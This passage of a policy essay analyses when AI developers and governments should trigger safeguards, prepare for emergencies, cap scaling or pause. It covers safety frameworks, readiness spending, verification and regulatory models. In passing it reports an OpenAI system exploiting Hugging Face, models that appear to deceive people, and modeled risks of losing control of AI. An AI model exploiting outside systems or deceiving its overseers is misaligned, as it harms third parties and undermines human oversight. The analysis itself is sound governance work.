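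Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research may also come too late to prompt a revision of other triggers. A model can cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If doubling times fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a nine-month response to any other danger would have to start at 3% of the danger level instead of 18%. A company that waits for the threshold before revising its other triggers may already have passed the 3% level.

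Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the margin formula. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment, and it may adjust them or test more often if progress is faster than its safety buffer allows for. This is sensible, but the buffer has to cover more than the time between assessments. If the laboratory in the audit covered only the three months between tests, its trigger would be at 56% of the danger level. Google also says it may choose specific protections only when a model reaches a critical level, which could lengthen its response lag.

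OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also from OpenAI, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up new ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. The High level can therefore serve as an early warning for the Critical one, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much time should separate them.

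OpenAI applied this trigger to its model Astra. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reports that after a few days of test results, OpenAI had decided the previous night that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model two days later.

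A company that acts when it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached the danger level responds earlier than one that waits for proof. The 27 days from announcement to release also suggest a short lag, for which the formula would allow a trigger at 84% of that level. But the model may already be at 100% when the company acts, so the company has to gain time by holding back the release.

Developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, must define tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must also allow a safety margin for uncertainties such as later improvements to the model, and run lighter tests at points defined by, for example, time or training compute. Each developer decides the size of its own margin. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's public summary of how it meets these requirements.

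### How many false alarms to accept

The formula gives the latest trigger that works if the forecast is exactly right. Since forecasts are often wrong, a laboratory may want a much lower trigger, which will cause more false alarms.

Suppose the laboratory has cut its lag to six months, so the formula allows a trigger at 31%. The other numbers come from the act-now test: the danger is real with probability 5%, acting now costs 1, an emergency response costs 2, and a real danger causes harm of 100 if there is no protection. If the standard deviation of actual warning times is half their average, a trigger at 31% would be too late for 57% of real dangers.

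The table compares lower triggers at a doubling time of 3.6 months. It assumes that the false alarm rate is 5% for the highest trigger and doubles each time the laboratory halves the trigger. Each false alarm causes a full emergency response.

| Trigger, as a share of the danger level | Real dangers met too late | False alarm rate | Expected cost from real dangers | Expected cost of false alarms | Total |
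|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 43% | 5% | 2.19 | 0.10 | 2.29 |
| 1/8 | 19% | 10% | 1.01 | 0.19 | 1.20 |
| 1/16 | 9% | 20% | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 1/32 | 5% | 40% | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.09 |

The best of these triggers is 1/16, about a fifth of what the formula allows. It is the only one cheaper than acting now, even though about four in five of its alarms would be false. At these costs, managers should expect false alarms and not raise the trigger after several in a row.

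The table leaves out missed signals. If a model can become dangerous while its test scores are still below the trigger, lowering the trigger will catch some of these cases, but it won't catch dangers that the tests don't measure. If those make up more than about 2% of real dangers, acting now is cheaper than waiting for the best trigger in the table.

### One trigger or several

A laboratory can reduce the cost of false alarms by doing less at first. Suppose it takes a preparatory step at 1/32 of the danger level, which costs 0.2 and cuts the remaining lag from six months to three. It then starts the full response at 1/8 of the danger level. If the preparation is finished by then, only about 3% of real dangers arrive too soon, and the plan's expected cost is about 0.51, compared with 0.91 for the best single trigger.

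This ladder works well because the two steps need different amounts of evidence. A laboratory can justify a small expense on a weak warning sign. By the time it has to decide on the large expense, it has better evidence and less left to build.

Several frameworks already include a threshold below the main one. In METR's sample policy, a developer begins with cheap, standard tests of general ability and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. A high enough score leads to more intensive tests, which determine the protections the developer needs. In April 2026 Google added "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe, with proportionate protections.

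A ladder's weakness is that a company can keep taking small steps instead of the large one. More testing is almost always a reasonable response to an ambiguous result, and it can go on until the model has launched. If the company publishes a hard trigger, such as a score above which it may not release the model, outsiders can see whether it kept its promise. A good compromise is to allow discretion on the lower rungs and make the last one a hard trigger.

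### Compute, dates and incidents

Capability tests measure something close to the danger, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Before a training run begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so a compute trigger can take effect earlier. Under METR's sample policy, a developer that wants to scale up its leading model must first get a third party to approve its case that the next round won't take the model past a hazardous level without the necessary protections.

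As training methods improve, later models can reach a dangerous level of capability with less compute, so a fixed limit on raw compute tends to become too lax. Effective compute adjusts for these improvements, but the adjustment is only as accurate as the developer's estimate of its own progress.

Dates are the easiest triggers to check. A deadline every few months also covers models that have improved through better tools or prompting without a new training run. But a date arrives whether or not a danger exists, so it is better suited to triggering a test than an expensive protection.

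Incidents are hard to dispute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response after one of its systems exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet. Partly because of the incident, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

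An incident gives useful warning only if it is much smaller than the catastrophe the laboratory wants to prevent. It may be reasonable to hope for such a warning before a major cyberattack, since minor breaches are common, but relying on one is a poor plan for an engineered pandemic, which could itself be the first incident. An essay in Transformer, an AI policy publication, makes this case against waiting for evidence of harm and adds that legislation might take another 24 months after a model crosses a tripwire. At the current pace of AI progress, legislators would have to start at 1% of the danger level, when few people would take the sign seriously.

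### When to resume

A laboratory that pauses when a trigger fires also needs a condition for resuming. A model that has gained a dangerous capability will normally keep it, so the condition should describe the protection rather than the capability, for example that a team of skilled attackers failed to get past the filters within a stated time. METR's sample policy gives a developer four weeks from the start of its tests to confirm that its security matches its model's capabilities. If it misses that deadline, it must halt further development until it can confirm this.

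If the laboratory thinks the result was a false alarm, it may want to test again, but a single score below the trigger shouldn't be enough to clear the model. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring below the trigger on any one test. If the laboratory repeats the test five times and accepts the lowest score, it has a 67% chance of clearing that model. It should decide beforehand how many tests it will run and how it will combine the results.

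The evidence needed to resume should also be stronger than the evidence needed to stop. A laboratory can reasonably stop because it can't rule out a danger, but that uncertainty is no reason to continue. OpenAI applies this rule to its monitoring of training and tests. When the monitoring system raises its highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

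OpenAI's larger decisions had less definite conditions. After the Hugging Face incident, it let each kind of research resume only when it met new security requirements, so safe work did not have to wait for the rest. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI waited for more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. Without a stated threshold, a company under commercial pressure may settle for whatever evidence it has when the delay becomes too expensive.

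### When a company reinterprets its trigger

Once a model reaches a trigger, a company may decide that the trigger didn't mean what it seemed to mean. Some critics have therefore proposed retroactive if-then commitments, in which a company asks what it would have promised several years ago and keeps that promise now. In 2020, a cautious developer might have promised to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done both, or come close. On this view, developers should now pause until safety researchers agree on the right protections and those protections are in place. Doubts about whether the behaviour was really deceptive wouldn't excuse a developer from pausing, since a sensible promise would have covered systems that only looked dangerous.

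The usual reply is that people chose the early thresholds badly. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many current tests and protections could look ill-conceived in a year or two. Anthropic's first policy required stronger protections once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and operate independently. A year later the company decided that this level did not require the stronger protections, and made it a "checkpoint" for further testing and faster preparation. It said it had chosen the original threshold partly to have something in place while it learned about the threats.

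Companies do need to correct mistakes like this. A commitment that nobody can correct would lock developers into expensive protections against things that turned out to be harmless, and few would sign another. Retroactive commitments are also easy to invent, because nobody wrote the promise in 2020 and each critic can imagine the version that supports their present view.

But a developer can use this reply to excuse almost any change, and outsiders often can't tell a correction from an evasion. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements of its ASL-3 protections so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued, plausibly, that the main biological risk came from many users getting around the filters, which was more likely than an employee stealing the weights. Still, it made the change in the same month it first activated the protections, which gives outsiders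 a reason to be suspicious.

The threshold for automated research is even more open to interpretation. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's October estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was almost exactly at the threshold, with a range extending well above and below it.

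A company can reduce the suspicion by applying a revised trigger only to later models and keeping the old one for any model that has already reached it or is about to. If the old trigger was a mistake, the company takes one unnecessary precaution. It could also promise to pause briefly and explain itself in writing before releasing any model that reaches a published trigger, even one it now thinks mistaken. This keeps the useful part of the retroactive proposal, which is that the company has to deal with a warning it once thought important, but relies on a promise the company actually made.

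## Paying for readiness and slowing in part

A laboratory that responds slowly has to set its triggers low and accept many false alarms. It can avoid some of them by spending a small amount on readiness before any trigger fires, so that it can take the full precaution quickly later. If the danger never comes, it loses only that amount.

A laboratory might build and test a filter without switching it on, or move its model weights to a secure facility before they need that much protection. A government might train inspectors, draft legal powers, or develop technical means to halt training and check that developers have stopped.

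### What readiness is worth

In the main example of the act-now test, the full precaution costs 1 today, and waiting with a six-month response lag costs 1.18 on average, so the laboratory should act now. If preparation cuts the lag to three months, waiting costs 0.68 and becomes the better choice. This saves 0.32 compared with acting now, so readiness is worth up to 0.32, or about a third of the cost of the full precaution.

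Readiness lowers the cost of waiting by 0.51. A laboratory with a six-month lag would not have waited without readiness, so its saving is smaller. A regulator whose legislature refuses to approve the full precaution has to wait either way, so readiness saves it the full 0.51.

Almost all of this value comes from speed. If preparation also cut the cost of the emergency response from 2 to 1.5, readiness would be worth only 0.02 more, because the laboratory pays for that response only if the danger is real, which is unlikely.

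The table shows how the value of cutting the lag from six months to three depends on the probability of the danger.

| Probability that the danger is real | Best cost, six-month lag | Best cost, three-month lag | Value of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 4% | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 7% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

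Readiness is most valuable, at about 0.43, when the probability of danger is 4.2%, where a laboratory with a six-month lag would be undecided between acting and waiting. Above 7.4%, readiness has no value because the laboratory should take the full precaution no matter how fast it could respond later. A company that says it is preparing because the danger is very likely may therefore be doing too little.

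Too little readiness can also be worth nothing. Cutting the lag from twelve months to six saves nothing in the main example, since acting now is still better than waiting. The savings begin only when the lag falls below 4.9 months, and after that they are large. Going from three months to one saves another 0.38. A laboratory that funds half a preparation programme may therefore get much less than half the benefit.

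Missed signals create a similar problem. Suppose 10% of real dangers give no usable sign. Waiting with a six-month lag then costs 1.57, compared with 1 for acting now. Halving the laboratory's lag reduces the cost of waiting to 1.11, and improving its tests until they miss nothing reduces it to 1.18. Neither improvement is worth anything alone, because acting now would still cost less. Making both improvements reduces the cost of waiting to 0.68, but a manager who judged the two proposals separately would reject both.

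Preparation also needs upkeep, since trained staff leave and attackers find ways around filters. If readiness costs 0.1 to set up and 0.1 a year to maintain, the laboratory will have spent the whole 0.32 after a little over two years. Readiness for a distant danger should therefore consist mainly of things that last, such as a secure building or a law.

### Inspectors and the means to halt training

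Governments that might want to stop a dangerous training run have a lot to prepare. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) listed the measures that a coordinated halt might need and graded how ready each one was. Tracking shipments of AI chips and inspecting data centres face no technical obstacle. Controls built into the chips, which could report a chip's location or restrict its use, did not yet have working prototypes. Most of the plans for a halt that the paper examined depend on some measures at this lowest grade. In one plan, "Last-minute Wake-up", world leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm, which would leave very little time to develop new measures.

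*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long the preparation would take. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them in. The vast majority of the other methods would need years of research first. One of the more promising is a tamper-proof processor attached to each AI chip, which could check what the chip is doing. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

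If a government had the 10.8 months of warning in the earlier audit and started at the first sign, it could send inspectors in time but could not finish the processor. It should therefore pay for the hardware research well before any sign appears. Chip tracking is also urgent, even though the technology is ready, because Barnett and colleagues expect it to get harder the longer governments wait.

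Funders had spent very little on preparing to verify AI agreements by 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports $4.1 million in grants for secure chip hardware in 2024 and projects another $2 million to $10 million from a programme announced in 2025. Little or no work had been done on most of the problems it lists.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the name "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. It argues that people who see no need for a halt should still want the ability to order one, which is the standard argument for a real option. But the report favours an eventual halt, so a sceptic could reasonably worry that once governments have the switch, its supporters will press them to use it.

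### Spending almost without limit

The most ambitious case for readiness comes from two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. They propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

- AI could plausibly bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
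- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Most of their policies give governments better information. Developers would report test results and security measures to a government agency, publish the less sensitive details, and let independent auditors check what they report and publish. The law would protect employees who disclose serious dangers. Governments would also fund their own testing bodies, set security standards for model weights, and hire more experts than they need today, perhaps with a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency.

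These measures need not burden companies much. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

They also want rules that agencies can update. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying system. An agency could have changed the definition fairly quickly, but legislators would have had to pass a new bill.

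Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this capacity. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, the 5% chance that it improves such an important transition would justify its cost a thousand times over.

#### Options that nobody uses

Governments may never use most of this capacity, but it can still be worth paying for, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down. Readiness can't be worth more than the full precaution costs, though, because a government could always take the full precaution now instead.

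That limit may still be very high. Suppose strict regulation would cost the economy $100 billion, an emergency response $200 billion, and the catastrophe $10 trillion. These figures have the same proportions as the main example, so cutting the lag from six months to three is worth up to $32 billion. Winter and Bullock's case is therefore strongest if they are right that early regulation would badly damage innovation. Someone who thinks strict rules would be cheap should want them, and has less reason to pay for readiness.

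Spending is also worthwhile only if it reduces the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) modelled people who divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. In the main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones valued a life at $10 million, as US agencies do, and ignored future generations. The best policy was to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

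Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the simulations, because the risk was very low or the spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If spending were five times less effective, it would buy only 60 cents' worth, and the best amount to spend would be zero even though extinction is at stake.

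The same value of life gives a rough check on "a thousand times over". At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of working would therefore pay for itself if success lowered the risk of extinction by about six in a million. For the programme to justify its cost a thousand times over, success would have to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. It is easy to believe that a good testing agency could achieve the smaller reduction, but much harder to believe that every item in a budget could achieve the larger one.

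Governments now spend so little on readiness that they could spend much more without settling this question. Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

#### Powers that governments misuse

A government could also use its new powers badly. In the main example, readiness is worth 0.32 and the catastrophe does harm of 100, so a 0.32% chance that the new powers lead to something equally bad, such as a permanent loss of democracy, would cancel the whole benefit. Lesser abuses are more likely and would also reduce the benefit.

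Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal because governments could abuse them. They point to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They think reporting rules, testing and better hiring are much harder to abuse.

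This restraint makes the government slower. Better information shortens the time it takes to detect and judge a danger, but officials still need legal authority to act. If the legislature takes a year to pass a law, the total lag is more than a year, and saving a month or two on detection has no value under the act-now test. The information could still improve the eventual law.

A legislature could deal with much of this by passing a narrow power in advance. The power would come into force only when a stated trigger was met, expire after a fixed period and be open to challenge in court. Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules of this general kind. Such a power would cut the lag far more than a bill that had been drafted but not passed, and would be harder to abuse than a general emergency power. Bullock admits, though, that he can't promise no government will abuse its new authority.

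#### Warnings too short to use

If a danger gives no usable sign, a government gains nothing from being able to respond quickly. Winter and Bullock's information policies would reduce the share of dangers that go unseen, which faster inspectors could not do.

They accept that preparation might stop being enough if dangerous systems were about to arrive, but they don't explain how a government would recognise that moment. The act-now test suggests that a government should stop preparing and act when the losses from waiting would exceed those from the full precaution, even if it then responded as fast as it realistically could.

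### Learning by building and learning by waiting

Readiness shortens the time needed to respond, and slower development can lengthen the warning. For example, the earlier audit's warning of 10.8 months would grow to 15 months if capability doubled every five months instead of every 3.6. A slower pace also gives people more time to learn about each system before developers build the next.

Whether slowing down helps people learn depends on where the knowledge comes from. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo separate what people learn by scaling a technology up from what they learn as time passes. A developer may have to train a larger model to discover a new ability. But researchers may need months to understand an existing model, however many larger ones the developer trains.

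A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. A technology is safe with probability 0.6, and society can adopt it at a low or high level for two years. If it is safe, it brings yearly benefits of 10 at the low level and 20 at the high level. If it is dangerous, it does yearly harm of 10 at the low level and 30 at the high level. Once society reaches a level, it cannot reduce it.

On average, the low level is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 a year and the high level is worth nothing. If society will never learn more, it should choose the low level.

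Now suppose that the passage of one year will reveal whether the technology is safe. If society starts at the low level, it gains 2 on average in the first year. In the second year it moves to the high level if the technology is safe and is stuck at the low level if it isn't, for an average of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. The total is 10. If society does nothing in the first year, it can adopt the high level in the second year if the technology is safe and avoid the technology completely if it isn't. This is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 on average, so waiting is better.

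If society can learn only from a year of use at the low level, starting becomes better than waiting. Starting is still worth 10, but a society that waits knows no more in the second year and can expect only 2.

The case for waiting depends on irreversibility. If society could abandon a dangerous technology after the first year, starting at the low level would be worth 2 + 12 = 14, which is better than waiting even when the news comes with time. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the level can't fall. That assumption is realistic for published model weights but too strict for an AI model kept on its developer's servers, where it overstates the benefit of slowing research that the developer could still stop.

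### Why a limit can be safer than a tax

In practice, the developer learns more than the regulator, and learns it first, so the regulator cannot simply choose the best level of development each year. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for the rule that best protects society when the regulator has no idea what the developer will learn. They assumed that learning comes only from development, and that the developer always wants to go at least as far as society would want on the same evidence.

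The best rule in their model is a fixed fee for taking part, followed by a hard quota. Below the quota, the developer pays no extra tax for going further, so it responds freely to bad news. Because the developer is more eager to continue than society is, any news bad enough to make it stop would make society want to stop too. An extra tax could make the developer stop when society would prefer it to continue. At the quota, the developer has to stop whatever it believes.

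The quota guards against what they call weak optimism, in which the developer is hopeful enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would stop. Suppose each unit of scale brings a benefit of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 1 to the developer if it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the rest of society also suffers harm equal to 0.01 times the square of the scale. A developer who thinks the chance of safety is slightly above one half will scale up as far as possible. The expected loss to society is about 50 at a scale of 100 and about 5,000 at a scale of 1,000.

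A tax of 0.5 per unit would make the developer wait until it was 75% confident, but the developer would then still scale up to the maximum. At a scale of 1,000, society's expected loss would be about 2,000, while the tax would raise only 500. A tax that rose steeply enough with scale would limit the loss, and a hard quota is the extreme version of such a tax.

When a developer is untaxed or pays a constant tax per unit, the worst kind of learning is a long period without bad news. Each month without bad news raises the developer's confidence just enough to keep them going. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as engineered pandemics.

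They compare their rule to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test products under supervision without meeting all the usual requirements. According to *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set one up. The comparison is loose because a developer can stay out of the sandbox and keep scaling, while the model's quota applies to everyone.

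### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* extends the earlier result to a technology that people also learn about by waiting. The best rule becomes an adaptive speed limit, a hard cap on how far the developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. For AI, the regulator might first let effective compute grow threefold a year, compared with ninefold in Anthropic's example of a normal year, and raise the cap after good results.

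The regulator sets each period's cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. In the example where news comes with time, the regulator would allow nothing in the first year, then the high level if the technology proved safe. Suppose the developer keeps all the benefits but bears only a quarter of the harm. Without a cap, it would go straight to the high level, and society's average gain would fall from 12 to zero.

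#### The worst-case guarantee

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee than this cap. The worst case is the worst across everything the developer might privately learn and all preferences that make it less cautious than society. Under the cap, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator made every decision itself.

Part of the proof is simple. The developer might know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can do better than the regulator's own best plan. So no rule can guarantee a better result than that plan.

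It is harder to show that the cap always achieves this much. A developer with extra information may choose to go more slowly than the cap allows, perhaps because it has found a problem or expects important news. If slowing down is worth the lost profits to a developer that bears only part of the harm, it is even more worthwhile for society, which bears all of it. Private information can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan.

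The cap that provides this guarantee still holds the developer back if it privately discovers that the technology is safe, so society loses some benefits. The regulator can't just take the developer's word that the technology is safe, because a developer with much weaker evidence would make the same claim.

The worst-case guarantee protects society whatever the developer knows or wants, but it also relies on the regulator's own estimate of the danger. If the regulator thinks the chance of safety is 60% when the evidence supports only 30%, it will set the cap too high and the theorem won't help. A regulator that learns nothing can't adapt the cap to new evidence, so an adaptive cap depends on the kind of expertise that Winter and Bullock want governments to buy.

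#### Why the regulator would keep to it

Their second theorem is about whether the regulator would still want to follow the rule later. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another rule would do at least as well in every case it still considers possible, and better in some. Suppose the regulator in the example bans the technology for both years, whatever it learns. If the technology turns out to be safe, the regulator will want to lift the ban, and a developer who expects this may not take the ban seriously.

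A rule can also fail because the developer slows down or speeds up to influence the regulator's next decision. Or the regulator may rule out some of the possibilities it designed the rule to guard against, and then see no reason to keep it.

The adaptive cap avoids these problems because it already equals what the regulator would choose at each moment. It is the only rule with the best worst-case guarantee that avoids them. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that any other rule with this guarantee must have the same cap and can differ only in what it pays or charges the developer below the cap. If such a rule rewarded the developer for getting closer to the cap, the regulator would later want to remove the reward so that the developer would be more willing to stop after bad news. Removing every such incentive leaves only the plain cap.

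Both theorems assume a single developer who knows everything the regulator knows, a technology that is either safe or dangerous, and a cap that nobody can break. The second theorem also assumes a finite number of possible technology levels. Time-consistency in this sense assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, so it doesn't guarantee that a real promise will last after an election changes the government.

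Slowing down can also give researchers time to make a technology safer. Both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's results still hold if a dangerous technology becomes safe at some rate, which may be slower at larger scales. But Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that slowing down adds months of exposure to existing models, while the risk from each new advance stays the same unless people use the time to improve safety.

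Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. It is also hard to specify in advance what evidence should raise the cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds it still unclear which conditions should lead governments to relax such limits. In an example scenario, Finke recommends a fixed period of restriction. A new organisation, set up when the period starts, would specify the conditions once the period ends.

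### The pause proposed in 2023

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo call the 2023 pause letter premature and acknowledge that they have the benefit of hindsight. But under their theory, whether a decision was right depends on what people knew when they made it.

In the two-year example, waiting is better on average, by 12 to 10, when news comes with time. But the technology is safe 60% of the time, and in those cases a society that waited has lost benefits of 10 for no gain. So it would usually judge its precaution premature in hindsight, even though waiting was the correct decision.

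The judgement also depends on how much researchers could have learned without scaling. The more they could have learned by studying the models of early 2023 for longer, the less knowledge a pause would have sacrificed. They seem to have needed larger models to learn about new abilities, since researchers can't test an ability that no model has yet. It is less obvious that they needed larger models to develop methods of understanding and controlling models, since they could have developed many of these on older systems.

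Koh and Sanguanmoo also wrote in June 2026 that "perhaps we are still some distance from warranting any policy action". This is harder to defend than their verdict on 2023, because less than three months later OpenAI concluded that one of its models had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. A cap that adapts to evidence should respond to such a finding, even if a pause in 2023 would have been a mistake.

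## Choosing when to use a limited pause

A country or company can delay AI development for only so many months before rivals catch up, so it has to choose when to pause. If it uses those months early, it has none left when its models are most dangerous, but if it saves them, people may know too little about safety when they need that knowledge.

*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 paper by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months. The group thinks that if American companies stopped, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying the outputs of American models and using American methods.

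### Four ways to use a year

The forecasters describe four ways for the US government to slow its own companies:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their best models and use all their compute to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- **A lag.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
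- **A risk ceiling.** Independent assessors estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government caps it at, for example, a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so the forecasters would make companies publish the work they do with the compute reserved for safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then give its discoveries to its competitors.

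In August the group thought a well-run risk ceiling would be best because it would slow companies most near the end, when models are most dangerous but can also help most with safety research. Fixed shares gain most of their extra time earlier. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that by December the group had decided a risk-based system was the wrong method for now and favoured caps on the compute that companies use for AI research.

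The length of a pause can differ greatly from the delay it causes. Lifland estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised to try a 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to improve later ones. If this practice continued throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A regulator with one year of pause to use should count the delay to dangerous capabilities, rather than the weeks for which some activity stops.

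### Two kinds of hazard

Gan modeled the timing decision using the forecasters' guesses. The model starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost all intellectual work. At full speed, this takes 18 months in the model, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way.

The danger comes from two sources. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability, which could cause a disaster in any month it runs. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Gan compares the two to mountaineering, where a climber faces some danger for each day spent high up and some for each stretch climbed.

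Only state hazard continues during a pause, but the same steps still have to be taken afterward, so the main benefit of pausing comes from safety research. In the model, research builds knowledge that lowers both state and step hazard from then on. A month of research at the usual level of effort (5% of compute) removes 8.3% of future hazard.

Nobody has measured that 8.3%. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual effort and no growth in compute, would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which the forecasters had guessed a risk ceiling could do. The model assumes that pausing works, so it can't be used as evidence that it does. It can show when a pause would work best if the guess is roughly right.

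### What one month is worth

Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to a total of 1.386. The value of pausing for a month is the amount it takes off this total:

(knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

At the start, the developer gains 0.086 units of knowledge a month, the whole 1.386 lies ahead, and keeping the current model for a month adds only about 0.002. The month is worth

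0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

A one-month pause at the start therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

Progress is so uneven in this scenario that three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. At month 15, about 1.04 of the hazard remains, but the model is now dangerous enough that keeping it for another month adds 0.053. A month's pause would therefore lower the total hazard by 0.086 × 1.04 − 0.053, or about 0.036. At month 17, a pause would raise the total by about 0.13, making a catastrophe more likely.

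The value also depends on what the developer does with the compute it would have used to make models more capable.

| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Value of the first month | Pausing stops helping at |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.5 times usual | 0.057 | Month 14.8 |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | Usual | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Capability research's share moves to safety | 2.16 times usual | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |

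Some learning continues in the first row because Gan assumes that half of it needs no special compute. A laboratory might learn from watching the models it has already released. In the last row, safety research gets 11 times its usual compute, but learning is only about twice as fast because researchers run the most useful experiments first.

### Starting now or starting later

Suppose the developer can pause for 12 months and moves its capability research compute into safety for the whole pause. Afterwards it follows its original development path a year late. In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the start, which lowers the risk from 75% to 15%.

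That result depends heavily on how productive safety research is. If research were half as productive and the risk without a pause were still 75%, the same formula would give a remaining risk of about 38%. At a quarter of the productivity, it would give 56%.

The best starting date is less sensitive to the overall level of danger, and reducing every hazard in the same proportion leaves it unchanged. Many people think the risk is much lower than 75%; Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put it between 5% and 10%. If the risk without a pause were 25%, the pause at the start would reduce it to about 3%.

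A later pause might be better for two reasons, both of which Gan tested. Stronger models could make safety research more productive by helping with it. Knowledge gained early might also go out of date, for example if a method for examining one kind of model failed on the next design.

| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best start | Risk after pausing at once | Risk after the best start |
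|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

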